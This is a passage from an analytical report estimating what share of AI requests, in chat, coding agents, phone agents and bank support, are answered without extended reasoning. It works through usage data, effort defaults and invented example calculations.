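OpenRouter's customers choose from more than 300 models, and over half of the platform's use comes from outside the United States. Many customers are programmers, and programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to over 50% by the end of the study. Among open-weight models, more than half of the tokens went to role-play, such as interactive stories and games. The data leave out requests sent under direct contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic, such as those from a bank's help desk, and requests to small open models that companies run on their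 own computers. Both kinds of request may come from routine, high-volume work, so OpenRouter's data probably overstate how much reasoning companies use.

Promotions can also affect the figures. xAI made some of its models free to use for a time, and Aubakirova and colleagues excluded that traffic when they ranked reasoning models. It is less clear whether they excluded it from the overall share of tokens.

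Volcano Engine's customers are closer to ordinary business users than OpenRouter's are. datayuan and Caixin Global both report that the company had 49.2% of China's public cloud market for language models in the first half of 2025. At 30 trillion tokens a day, Doubao models handled as much text in three or four days as the OpenRouter study covered. That total may include ByteDance's own apps, but the 18% appears in a passage about business customers. The Volcano Engine figure therefore deserves more weight than OpenRouter's in an estimate of company use, even though its unit isn't stated. However, it comes from one country and from a period when reasoning was unusually expensive to use on that platform.

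All of these figures predate the main changes to API defaults in 2026. OpenRouter's data end in November 2025, when a Claude request with no reasoning setting got a direct answer. The same request to Sonnet 5 or Opus 5 now gets reasoning, and some of the strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, always reason. Poe does not appear to have published a newer share. A new measurement would probably show more reasoning than the 2025 figures, unless high-volume work with reasoning set to "none" has grown even faster.

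## Counting coding agents and models that decide when to reason

Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, use a model to write and change software. One instruction to an agent can lead to dozens of requests to the model, which may use reasoning for only a few of them. A task can therefore count as using reasoning even though the model answered most of the requests without it.

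### One bug fix, call by call

To open a file or run a program, a model writes a tool call, a short instruction such as "open invoice.py" that the agent's software carries out. The software adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model as a new request. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix invoices that show the wrong total when a customer has a discount. The log below is invented.

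| Call | What the model does | Reasoning tokens | Other output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plans the fix and searches the code for "discount" | 900 | 80 |
| 2 | Opens the invoice file | 0 | 40 |
| 3 | Opens the discount file | 0 | 40 |
| 4 | Opens the tests | 0 | 40 |
| 5 | Edits the calculation | 400 | 250 |
| 6 | Runs the tests | 0 | 30 |
| 7 | Works out why a test failed and opens the tax file | 600 | 60 |
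| 8 | Revises the edit so that the discount comes before tax | 0 | 200 |
| 9 | Runs the tests again | 0 | 30 |
| 10 | Searches for other uses of the function | 0 | 50 |
| 11 | Runs the full set of tests | 0 | 30 |
| 12 | Reports the result | 0 | 150 |

The model reasoned on 3 of the 12 calls. The other 9 calls, or 75%, were direct but produced only 21% of the output tokens, and the task as a whole still counts as reasoned.

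Real agents probably show a similar pattern. Anthropic tells developers that Claude typically does most of its reasoning in the first request after a new user message, and can skip reasoning in later requests that only process a tool's result. In Anthropic's sample exchange, Claude reasons before calling a weather tool for Paris, then reports the temperature without reasoning again.

If the first call in a task always uses extended reasoning and each later call uses it with probability q, the expected share of calls answered without it in a task with n calls is (1 − q) × (n − 1) / n.

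| Calls per user message (n) | q = 0 | q = 20% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| 12 | 92% | 73% | 46% |
| 40 | 98% | 78% | 49% |

For long tasks, the direct share is close to 1 − q, so q is the most important number for estimating it. The number of user messages also affects the share. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* advises people to batch their questions because every user turn adds reasoning. Following that advice reduces the number of first calls and raises the direct share for the same work.

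A direct call inside an agent's task can draw on earlier reasoning, unlike a direct answer in a chat where no reasoning has taken place. When the model opens the discount file in call 3, for example, the plan from call 1 is normally still in the conversation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that showed how much this can matter. From 26 March to 10 April 2026, Claude Code kept deleting older reasoning from sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. Claude could still reason on new requests, but it became forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools. A count of reasoned calls might not have shown any change. Such a count is therefore more useful if it separates direct calls with earlier reasoning still in the conversation from those without.

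### What adaptive thinking leaves to the model

With adaptive thinking, Claude can think on one call and skip thinking on the next with the same settings. The effort level changes how readily it thinks. At low effort, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks, and at medium it may skip thinking on simple queries. At high effort, it thinks on most requests that would benefit. At the two levels above that, extra high and max, it thinks more often and more deeply.

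Anthropic has changed its description of the top effort levels. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Effort* said that Claude almost always thinks at high effort and above. By early September, it said that Claude "always thinks" at extra high and max. The late October version dropped that claim and warned that no level guarantees thinking on every request. The newer models may behave differently, or Anthropic may have corrected a description that was never quite right. Someone who relied on the September version would have counted every call at extra high as reasoned.

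So Claude can skip reasoning on a call even when the user can't turn reasoning off. The earlier estimate that Sonnet 5.5 reasons on close to 100% of API requests at high effort may hold for single hard questions, but it is probably too high for agents. Anthropic also reports that thinking per request tends to decrease as a conversation gets longer, which would affect agents more than most chats.

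OpenAI's coding models may skip reasoning on easy steps too, and this could include GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which reject the "none" setting.

An agent's software can also change how often Claude thinks without changing the effort level:

- It can add a sentence to the prompt. Anthropic suggests "Please think hard before responding." for planning steps and a request to answer directly for routine confirmations. On Haiku 5.5, asking for a direct answer doesn't reliably reduce thinking.
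- It can force the model to use a tool. On models that allow this with adaptive thinking, such as Opus 5, the response starts with the tool call and has no thinking. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 don't allow it.
- It can change the thinking setting partway through a turn, perhaps by mistake. Anthropic warns that its API may then turn thinking off for that request without returning an error.

Counting thinking blocks can also overstate extended reasoning, because some Claude models write short progress notes between tool calls, such as "Confirmed the bug, now editing the file", and the API returns those notes in thinking blocks.

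OpenAI (2026) has been adding GPT-6.1 Sol to Codex in stages. A beta feature lets the model delegate work within one API request to several subagents, which are separate model runs that each handle part of a task. A log with one line per API request could therefore combine work done with and without extended reasoning on the same line.

### Less reasoning per call, or fewer calls with any

Reasoning tokens can fall without the direct-answer share rising. As with OpenAI's figure for API growth, the total depends on the number of calls, the share that use reasoning and the average number of reasoning tokens in those calls. In the invoice example, the total is 12 × 25% × 633, or about 1,900 tokens. An agent doing 100 such tasks would use about 190,000 reasoning tokens. The next table shows three ways that total could fall by half.

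| Change | Calls | Reasoned calls | Reasoning tokens | Direct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 300 | 190,000 | 75% |
| Half as much reasoning on each reasoned call | 1,200 | 300 | 95,000 | 75% |
| Half as many reasoned calls | 1,200 | 150 | 95,000 | 87.5% |
| Half as many calls of every kind | 600 | 150 | 95,000 | 75% |

Lowering Claude's effort could cause all three at once. According to the current version of Anthropic's *Effort*, lower levels reduce thinking and lead to fewer tool calls, partly because the model combines several operations into one call.

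Higher effort could even increase the direct share. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* recommends raising effort if Claude skipped a file, didn't run the tests or stopped partway through a large change. Fixing those omissions takes extra calls, many of which may be direct. If higher effort took the invoice task from 12 calls, 3 of them with reasoning, to 20 calls, 4 of them with reasoning, the direct share would rise from 75% to 80%, even though the model reasoned on one more call.

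### How unevenly reasoning is spread

OpenAI gave a partial answer in September 2025, when it launched GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* compares the two models on OpenAI employees' traffic, sorting user turns by the number of tokens the model generated, including hidden reasoning. A user turn is everything the agent does in response to one message, so it may include many model calls. In the bottom 10% of turns, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5. In the top 10%, GPT-5-Codex spent twice as long as GPT-5 reasoning, editing, testing and revising.

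If GPT-5 used 1,000 tokens on an easy turn, GPT-5-Codex used about 63. Those tokens also had to cover the reply and any tool calls, which left little room for reasoning. OpenAI didn't report how many turns had no reasoning, so GPT-5-Codex could have skipped it on most easy turns or cut it to a line or two on all of them. The doubling on hard turns is in time rather than tokens, and GPT-5-Codex spent some of that time running tests. If tokens also doubled, the ratio of tokens on hard turns to tokens on easy turns was about 32 times as large as with GPT-5.

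These figures show that the amount of reasoning a coding model does can vary widely from turn to turn, but they cover only one company's employees and a model from 2025. Anthropic's documentation for the 2026 Claude models describes the pattern without giving figures. Anyone who runs an agent can measure it, since Claude's API reports the number of thinking tokens for each request. In one sample response from Anthropic, 312 of the 348 output tokens were thinking tokens.

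The most useful summary of such a log would give the share of calls with zero reasoning tokens, the median and mean for the rest, and the share of all reasoning tokens that came from the largest calls. In the invoice task, 75% of calls had no reasoning tokens. The other three had a median of 600 and a mean of 633, and the first call accounted for 47% of the total. The average over all 12 calls would be 158 tokens, but no call used close to that many.

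### Default effort in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic changed the default effort in Claude Code several times in 2026.

| Period | Default effort |
|---|---|
| February to 3 March | High |
| 4 March to 6 April | Medium, for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
| From 7 April | High again; extra high for Opus 4.7, released on 16 April |
| 22 November | Medium for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5; extra high for Opus 4.7; high for the rest |

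Anthropic lowered the default effort level in March because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen and people's usage allowances ran out. In its own tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks.

Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices at startup and made the effort control more visible, but most users stayed on medium effort. This is good evidence that defaults matter in coding tools as well as in chat, even when users are unhappy and have been told about the setting. Anthropic restored high effort as the default on 7 April and later called the March change "the wrong tradeoff". It had concluded that people would rather start with more intelligence and lower the effort for simple tasks.

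Lower effort doesn't explain all the complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three overlapping changes, each affecting different users at different times. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints reflected real problems in the software around the models, not in the models. Besides lower effort, the changes were the bug that deleted earlier reasoning and an instruction on 16 April to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. The instruction lowered the score on one of Anthropic's tests by 3%. The clearest evidence about effort is from 4 to 25 March, before the other two changes. Anthropic was already looking into reports in early March but at first found them hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback.

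Medium is again the starting effort level for most people, because Opus 5.5 is the default model on Claude Code's subscription plans, but it is not equivalent to medium in March. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, Opus 5.5 at medium matches or beats Opus 5 at high on coding tests, and it tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level. People who had saved a general effort level in their user settings also start Opus 5.5 at medium until they choose a level for that model. Someone who saw only the setting change from high to medium might therefore overestimate the drop in reasoning, or infer one that didn't happen.

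*Codex CLI Reasoning Tiers* (Vaughan, 2026) gives medium as the default for GPT-5.5 in the command-line version of Codex, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a change to Codex's default during 2026. Vaughan also shows a configuration with reasoning set to "none" for quick lookups and simple renames. The six levels that Raschka, who writes about machine learning, listed for GPT-5.6 in July start at "Light", so people who choose from that menu can reduce reasoning but not turn it off. Vaughan points out that Codex's app and command-line version don't show each other's settings, so teams may use two levels without noticing.

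### Code completion and helper models

Many code editors suggest the next few words or lines as a programmer types. Each suggestion usually takes one short request, often to a small model, and has to arrive before the programmer types something else. Even a few hundred reasoning tokens would take too long, so models probably generate nearly all of these suggestions without reasoning first.

Agents also make helper calls, for example to title a session or summarise a long conversation. In its guide to building agents, the software company Docker treats calls such as title generation separately so that hidden reasoning can't use up the space meant for visible text. Counting such calls as direct used to be safe on Claude's smallest model, because Haiku 4.5 didn't think by default. Haiku 5.5 thinks by default, at medium effort, though it may skip thinking on something as simple as a title. The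 version used can depend on the cloud provider. In Claude Code, "haiku" means Haiku 5.5 on Anthropic's API but Haiku 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry.

Completions can make up most of the requests in a count. Suppose a programmer gets 800 completions in a day, each 20 tokens long, and gives an agent 10 tasks like the invoice fix. For each task, the agent also makes two direct helper calls of 20 tokens each.

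| Requests included | Direct share of requests | Direct share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Agent calls only | 75% | 21% |
| Agent and helper calls | 79% | 22% |
| Agent calls, helper calls and completions | 97% | 50% |

The agent behaves the same way in all three rows. Estimates should therefore count completions separately, and a company's share of direct answers means little unless the reader knows whether it includes completions.

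### A rule for logs that give only the model's name

The name must identify the model that answered, which may differ from the one in the settings. Claude Code has a mode that plans with Opus and then writes the code with Sonnet. If a safety filter flags a request on a newer model, Claude Code may rerun it on an older one, such as Opus 4.8, and continue the session there.

Where the log allows it, the estimator first separates out completions and helper calls and counts them as direct unless token counts show otherwise. For the remaining calls, the estimator can assume that the model reasons on the first call after each user message and on 30% of later calls, with 10% and 80% as the low and high cases. These percentages are judgements. The 30% figure reflects Anthropic's description of where reasoning occurs in a loop, and the 80% figure allows for models that reason briefly on almost every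 step. With 12 calls per user message, these assumptions give the following direct shares.

| Model named in the log | Direct share of agent calls |
|---|---|
| No reasoning mode | 100% |
| Reasoning off by default in the API, such as Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.1 | 18% to 100%, depending on whether the agent's software turns it on |
| Reasoning on by default, such as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra | 64%, with a range of 18% to 83% |
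| Open-weight model that always reasons, such as GLM-5.3 | 0%, unless token counts show skipped reasoning |

If the log lists Claude Code as the source, Opus 4.8 belongs in the third row, because Claude Code normally turns thinking on. A log with 1,000 agent calls to Opus 5.5 would then have about 360 reasoned calls, with a plausible range of 180 to 820. Under the same rule, every task in that log counts as reasoned, because each begins with a reasoned call.

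## Finding the consequential work done without extended reasoning

A failed test often reveals a coding agent's mistake. Nobody runs tests on an answer about a child's dose of medicine or the deadline for an appeal, and a simple share of requests counts such an answer the same as a film recommendation. An estimate of how much important work is done without extended reasoning therefore has to classify requests by what could go wrong, as well as by whether the model used it.

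*Consequential work* is AI use in which a wrong answer could plausibly harm someone's health, safety, finances or legal standing, or waste a substantial amount of their working time. It includes unpaid and private matters but excludes much office work.

### A test for a single request

An estimator can apply the definition by asking three questions.

1. If the answer is wrong and someone acts on it, could anyone lose health, money, legal standing, safety or at least half a day of work?
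2. Will a person or program that can spot the mistake check the answer first?
3. Could someone undo the result quickly and cheaply?

A request is consequential if the answer to the first question is yes. If the other two answers are both no, it is also *unprotected*, because a mistake would probably do lasting damage. Half a day is an arbitrary threshold for "substantial working time", but an estimator needs some threshold and should publish it.

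| Request | At stake | Checked first? | Easy to undo? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parent asks how much fever medicine to give a toddler | Health | Probably not | No | Consequential, unprotected |
| A tenant asks how long she has to contest an eviction notice | Legal standing | Probably not | Not after the deadline | Consequential, unprotected |
| An office worker asks for a politer version of an email | Very little | Yes, before sending | Mostly | Not consequential |
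| A caller asks a bank's phone agent to freeze a stolen card | Money | Yes, with an identity check | Yes | Consequential, protected |
| A nurse asks for a draft reply to a patient about test results | Health | Yes, if the nurse reads it properly | No | Consequential, protected |
| A sales manager asks for notes of a call about prices, and the software then deletes the recording | Money | Only against people's memories | Not easily | Consequential, unprotected |

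Consequential questions aren't always hard. The medicine question looks like a simple lookup, so the parent has little reason to press a Think button, and a model that decides when to reason may well answer without reasoning. Routers and adaptive thinking mostly respond to difficulty, which is a poor measure of the stakes. Some people will turn on reasoning because they are worried about mistakes, but the published usage figures don't show how often.

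The text of a request usually shows what is at stake but rarely shows whether anyone will check the answer. Someone estimating from a log can therefore count consequential requests fairly well, but can only give a range for how many of them get answers that no one checks.

### Private questions and paid work

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify about 1.1 million messages from the Free, Plus and Pro plans, taking one from each sampled conversation. No person read the messages. The sample excludes people who used ChatGPT without logging in, gave an age under 18, or had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages.

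| Messages a day | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) | 8.0 times |
| Related to work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) | 3.4 times |

The share of work fell by almost half, but the amount of work more than tripled. A reader who saw only the percentages could easily conclude that people had stopped using personal accounts for their jobs.

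The 73% of messages classed as non-work would include consequential ones, such as those from the parent and the tenant in the examples. Non-work messages outnumbered work messages by about 2.7 to 1, so a work message would have to be 2.7 times as likely to be consequential for the two groups to contribute equal numbers of consequential messages. Work messages may not reach that ratio, because 40% of them were for writing. About two-thirds of all writing messages asked ChatGPT to change text that the user had supplied, and those users can compare the result with their original.

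Practical guidance, information seeking and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. Those categories are too broad to show how many questions concerned health, law or money, but even a small share would be a large number, since each percentage point was about 26 million messages a day in June 2025. At that volume, the 1.9% of messages about relationships and personal reflection, a share Chatterji and colleagues call fairly small, comes to about 50 million a day.

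OpenAI has since built products around two of these subjects. In July 2026, it began letting US adults on free and paid plans connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT. By September, more than 70% of the feature's users let ChatGPT draw on the data without asking each time. A similar feature for bank accounts reached Pro users in May, Plus users in June, and Free and Go users in October. OpenAI has not said whether questions asked through these features get more reasoning than others. If they don't, a free user who asks whether she can afford a loan gets the plan's quick default unless she selects Think.

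OpenAI doesn't intend the health feature for diagnosis or treatment, and the finance feature can't move money, place trades or file taxes. Any action is therefore left to the user, who has a chance to check the answer first, though people often ask such questions because they don't know the answer themselves.

OpenAI's 2026 updates give less detail about work. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says the balance between work and private use on consumer plans "continued in line with past trends" but gives no percentage. It reports that health-related documentation was among the fastest-growing work tasks. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sorts messages into 53 kinds of task and finds that within six months of signing up, people double the number of kinds they have tried. Consequential use may therefore grow with experience, since someone who starts with recipes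 may later bring a contract or a blood test.

### Work on personal accounts

Epoch AI concludes that a substantial share of workplace AI use takes place on free or personal accounts. In its late-2025 poll, 36% of Americans who had used AI in the past week had used it to help with their work. Only about 18% said their job provided an AI chatbot, and another 18% weren't sure.

The percentages support that conclusion but don't quite prove it. Even if everyone with a chatbot from their employer used AI for work, they would make up only half of the 36% who did. So at least half of the people using AI for work had no chatbot from their employer or didn't know whether they had one. If all the unsure people had one and used AI for work, they would account for the other half. That is very unlikely, though, and people with a chatbot from their employer may still use a personal account.

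In the poll, about 35% of office workers reported using AI for work, as did 26% of people in manual jobs that don't involve customers.

The 716 million daily work messages in OpenAI's data are more direct evidence, because all of them came from consumer plans. Most of them probably got direct answers. Under the assumptions used earlier, models reasoned on roughly 8% of Plus messages in mid-2025, before GPT-5, and on a far smaller share of free ones. Even if every work message had come from a Plus subscriber and had been three times as likely as other Plus messages to get reasoning, 76% of them, or about 540 million a day, would still have gotten direct answers. This calculation ignores Pro subscribers, who probably used reasoning more. It also counts all work messages, including many that will have been like the politer email.

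### Telephone agents

When Intercom, a customer-service software company now called Fin, extended its AI agent from chat and email to the phone, its main problem was delay. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that even brief pauses can lead callers to hang up or ask for a human. Intercom built Fin Voice on OpenAI's Realtime API, an interface for live speech that starts replying quickly. Delay fell by 48% from March, and Fin Voice resolved 53% of calls by itself. When it passed a call to a human agent, the agent resolved it 40% faster because Fin Voice had already completed the first steps.

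OpenAI doesn't mention a reasoning setting in its account of Fin Voice. The model probably answered directly, since long reasoning would have defeated the purpose of choosing that interface.

Fin Voice has since changed models. *Deploy Fin Voice* (Sher) describes the current model, Apex Flash 2.0, as Fin's own model for tasks where delay matters. *Fin Launches Fin Voice 2 With 24.5% Higher Resolution Rates* (Roche, 2026) reports that the version launched in June replies about half a second faster. If the 24.5% gain in resolution rate is relative to the earlier 53%, Fin Voice now resolves about 66% of calls, and if it is in percentage points, about 78%. The 53% and 24.5% figures both come from the company, and neither account establishes whether the model reasons.

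The evidence is better for Retell AI, which runs phone agents for more than 4,000 businesses. According to OpenAI (2026), Retell handled over 100 million calls a month by September 2026, up from 30 million early in the year, and OpenAI's models generated the replies on 80% of them. Retell tests models on difficult conversations drawn from real calls. In its October benchmark, it set their reasoning to "none" or "low", which suggests those are the realistic settings for a live call.

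GPT-6 Astra had the highest instruction-following score in that benchmark, at 89.7%. Astra doesn't accept the "none" setting, so it must have run at "low". Astra and GPT-6 Sol both took a median of 883 milliseconds to deliver a first sentence. Assuming a round 100 tokens per second, a model could generate fewer than 90 tokens in that time, including the sentence itself. So Astra either reasoned very briefly or skipped reasoning on most turns.

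Phone calls can't all count as direct, because Retell uses GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 for live replies, and developers can turn reasoning off only on GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't say how many calls each model handles. After a call, GPT-5.6 Terra analyses the transcript, with time for more reasoning because nobody is waiting on the line, but OpenAI doesn't say which reasoning setting is used.

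Voice systems also have ways to cover a pause. ChatGPT's voice mode can pass a hard question to a text model that reasons, and in October 2026 OpenAI gave it a wider range of short phrases for telling the user it is searching. If a system can talk while another model works, the need for a quick reply is a weaker reason to assume that it answers without extended reasoning. A spoken conversation may use both a voice model that replies at once and a second model that reasons, so an estimator should count the requests to each separately.

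Most of Retell's calls are probably routine, but some are not. At Pine Park Health, agents handle reminders and scheduling and record the outcomes in patients' medical charts, where a mistake could mean a missed appointment. Travelers, an insurer, uses an assistant built with OpenAI to take first reports of losses and create claims. According to OpenAI, Travelers expects the assistant to handle about 100,000 of these calls in its first year. That is fewer than Retell handles in an average hour, but each involves money. OpenAI doesn't name the model.

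Telephone agents have little effect on the share of all requests answered without extended reasoning. If each Retell call takes ten requests, 100 million calls a month make a billion requests. In June 2025, people on ChatGPT's consumer plans were already sending nearly 80 billion messages a month.

### Customer support and banking

Companies also choose answers without extended reasoning for written support, where a few seconds' wait matters less. Intercom planned to use reasoning models for Fin Tasks, which handles refunds, account changes and technical problems. OpenAI's *Intercom's three lessons for creating a sustainable AI advantage* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, was just as reliable in tests, as well as faster and cheaper.

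The test was fairly strict. Intercom ran each task five times and counted it as complete only if all five runs succeeded. If each run succeeds independently 90% of the time, only 59% of tasks pass. For 90% of tasks to pass, each run would have to succeed about 98% of the time. However, OpenAI was advertising its own model. The comparison also dates from July 2025, so it can't show how current reasoning models would do.

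Intercom also found that asking models to work step by step closed performance gaps on queries sent without extended reasoning. These replies still count as direct. But if the software hides the steps from the customer, they serve much the same purpose as extended reasoning, and a log of reasoning tokens would not include them.

Gradient Labs, a London company, automates support for banks. OpenAI's *Gradient Labs gives every bank customer an AI account manager* (2026) gives the example of a customer who reports a stolen card. The agent verifies the caller's identity, freezes the card, orders a replacement and answers questions about delivery. The bank can easily unfreeze a card frozen by mistake, but if the agent mistakes a thief for the customer and sends the replacement to a new address, the money may be gone before anyone notices.

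Gradient Labs measures whether an agent follows the correct procedure from start to finish. In an early test on the company's hardest procedures, GPT-4.1 did so 97% of the time, compared with 88% for the next-best provider's model. By April 2026 the company was moving much of its work to GPT-5.4 mini and nano, which reply in about 500 milliseconds. OpenAI doesn't say what reasoning setting the models use, but half a second leaves almost no time for reasoning.

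The safety of this arrangement depends on more than the mode. More than 15 guardrail systems run alongside each conversation, checking for things such as financial advice, signs that a customer is vulnerable, and attempts to bypass identity checks. Gradient Labs replays old conversations before going live, and banks start with lower-risk work on a small part of their traffic.

| Service | Model | Reasoning |
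|---|---|---|
| Fin Voice, 2025 | An OpenAI model through the Realtime API | Not stated; probably none |
| Fin Voice, current version | Apex Flash 2.0 | Not stated |
| Fin Tasks, July 2025 | GPT-4.1 | None, though some replies include working |
| Gradient Labs, April 2026 | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 mini and nano | None on GPT-4.1; not stated for the others |
| Retell, October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 | Can't be off on the first two; unknown on GPT-5.5 |
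| Travelers' claim assistant | Not stated | Not stated |

Apart from the Fin Voice updates, these examples come from OpenAI, which features customers that are doing well with its models. They show that businesses rely on direct or nearly direct answers in work involving money and accounts, but not how common this is.

### Transcripts, notes and drafts

In transcription, a speech model first turns the sound into text, normally without reasoning, and a language model may then summarise the text, with or without reasoning. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's dictation in June 2026, it reported at least 10% fewer word errors in the top languages it tested. If the old model got 5 words in 100 wrong, the new one would get at most 4.5 wrong. Most such errors are harmless, but a speech model can confuse "fifteen" with "fifty", and later reasoning can't reliably recover the correct number.

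Keeping the recording is therefore an important protection. A plugin that OpenAI launched in September 2026 takes notes in meetings and deletes the audio once the notes are ready. This is good for privacy, but it means nobody can check a disputed figure against what people said. The sales manager's notes count as unprotected for this reason.

For clinical messages, the answer to the second question depends on how the clinic reviews drafts. A nurse who checks every draft against the patient's record protects the patient whether or not the model reasoned, but the check is much weaker if she approves 60 drafts in an hour. Whether the model uses extended reasoning depends on the software she writes in. Clinical software uses the setting its developer chose, while a draft from a free ChatGPT account is probably a direct answer. The growth of health-related documentation on consumer plans suggests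 that some health workers write on personal accounts.

### How ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations

For a few weeks in 2025, OpenAI sent some messages to reasoning models because of the messages' stakes rather than their difficulty. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon route conversations with signs of acute distress to a model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI chose reasoning models because, in its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

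By the end of the month OpenAI was testing the system more widely. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described switching messages on "sensitive and emotional topics" to either a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for those topics. The Decoder reports that users had identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety", a name that suggests a chat model rather than a reasoning one. So some of the rerouted messages may have been answered without extended reasoning.

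In early October, OpenAI switched to sending the sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, which it had updated with help from health experts. Digitpatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress* quotes OpenAI's claim that Instant performed "just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on such questions. Speed was part of the reason, since OpenAI's post, quoted in CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions*, promised that Instant would help people "quickly". A person in distress may not wait a minute for a reply, so speed is a reasonable argument for a direct answer if the claim of equal quality holds.

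OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for free and Go users in December 2025, and its announcement didn't mention switching for safety. On 14 September 2026 it also ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro, but said ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes", so safety switching remains on at least those two plans. OpenAI doesn't name the model it now switches to for safety, but it can't be GPT-5 Instant, which was removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. Sensitive messages should count as direct unless OpenAI publishes something to the contrary.

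The September announcement also shows that Plus and Pro users who select Instant can't get reasoning automatically, apart from any safety switching, so there is less doubt about counting their Instant replies as direct.

### Whether reasoning would prevent the errors

A direct answer to a consequential question does harm only if it is wrong, and the mode matters only if reasoning would have got it right. The extra errors caused by answering directly are

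extra errors = requests × (error rate without reasoning − error rate with reasoning)

If a million requests have an error rate of 4% without extended reasoning and 2% with it, answering them without it produces 20,000 extra errors. There are no extra errors if the two rates are the same, however consequential the requests are.

The published comparisons from 2026 don't give false-claim rates for both direct and reasoned answers. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Both are quick models, so the figure shows how much direct answers improved, not how they compare with reasoned ones. OpenAI also didn't give a starting rate, so the drop could be from 10 false claims per 100 answers to fewer than 5, or from 2 to fewer than 1.

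Retell came closer to the necessary comparison by testing models with reasoning on and off. In its tests before GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 ranked first in both modes. OpenAI's account gives its score only with reasoning on, so the size of the difference is unclear from that account. Even with reasoning on, GPT-5.5 avoided made-up information only 88.0% of the time, failing in about one difficult conversation in eight.

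Anyone with access to a hybrid model could measure the gap in error rates by asking it the same consequential questions with reasoning on and off, then having experts mark the answers without knowing which mode produced them. Small tests would be misleading. If the true error rates were 12% and 8%, a tester using different questions in each mode would need nearly 900 per mode for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same questions in both modes would usually require fewer.

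There is a good case that the gap is small for much of this work. Many consequential requests, such as freezing a card or looking up a delivery, are routine and mainly require a model to follow a procedure. Intercom and Gradient Labs both tested models on their own tasks, and each chose a fast one. Waiting can also do harm, for example if a caller hangs up before reporting a stolen card.

That case is strongest for businesses that test their systems and add checks around them. It is much weaker for the parent and the tenant, who have no such checks, no record of past errors and often no way to recognise a wrong answer. Their questions may also be easy enough for a current model to answer directly, but the tests of refunds and phone calls don't show that. An estimate should therefore list private questions about health, law and money separately from automated support, even if both have the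 same share of direct answers.

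## Combining the evidence into an estimate

The share of requests answered without extended reasoning differs among free ChatGPT users, banks' support agents and programmers' coding agents, and these groups send very different numbers of requests. An estimate for the whole market therefore has to weight the share for each kind of use by its number of requests.

The procedure has five steps.

1. Divide use into segments, so that each request belongs to only one.
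2. Find the number of requests in each segment.
3. Give each segment a low, a central and a high direct-answer share.
4. Multiply each segment's volume by its share, add the results and divide by the total volume.
5. Change one input at a time and see which moves the result most.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a market has 100 requests. Chat accounts for 60 of them, API calls for 25 and coding agents for 15.

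| Segment | Requests | Low | Central | High | Direct requests (central) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60 | 80% | 90% | 97% | 54 |
| API | 25 | 50% | 75% | 90% | 18.75 |
| Coding agents | 15 | 15% | 30% | 70% | 4.5 |

The central shares give 77.25 direct requests, or 77%.

Estimating the share of tokens also requires the average length of a request in each segment. If a chat request is 1 unit long, an API request 4 and an agent request 20, the three segments contain 60, 100 and 300 units. Direct requests account for 54 + 75 + 90 = 219 of the 460 units, so the same traffic is 48% direct when measured by tokens.

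That calculation assumes direct and reasoned requests in the same segment are equally long. If each segment kept its total but reasoned requests were five times as long as direct ones, only 22% of tokens would come from direct requests.

The last step shows where better data would help, because moving one segment's share from its low to its high value changes the estimate by the width of that range times the segment's weight.

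| Share varied from low to high | Change by requests | Change by tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 10 points | 2 points |
| API | 10 points | 9 points |
| Coding agents | 8 points | 36 points |

All three segments matter about equally for estimating the share of requests, but anyone estimating the share of tokens should spend nearly all their time on agents.

### How much use there is

A volume can be published by a company, inferred from a published number, or assumed. Very few of the volumes needed for the estimate are published in the right unit.

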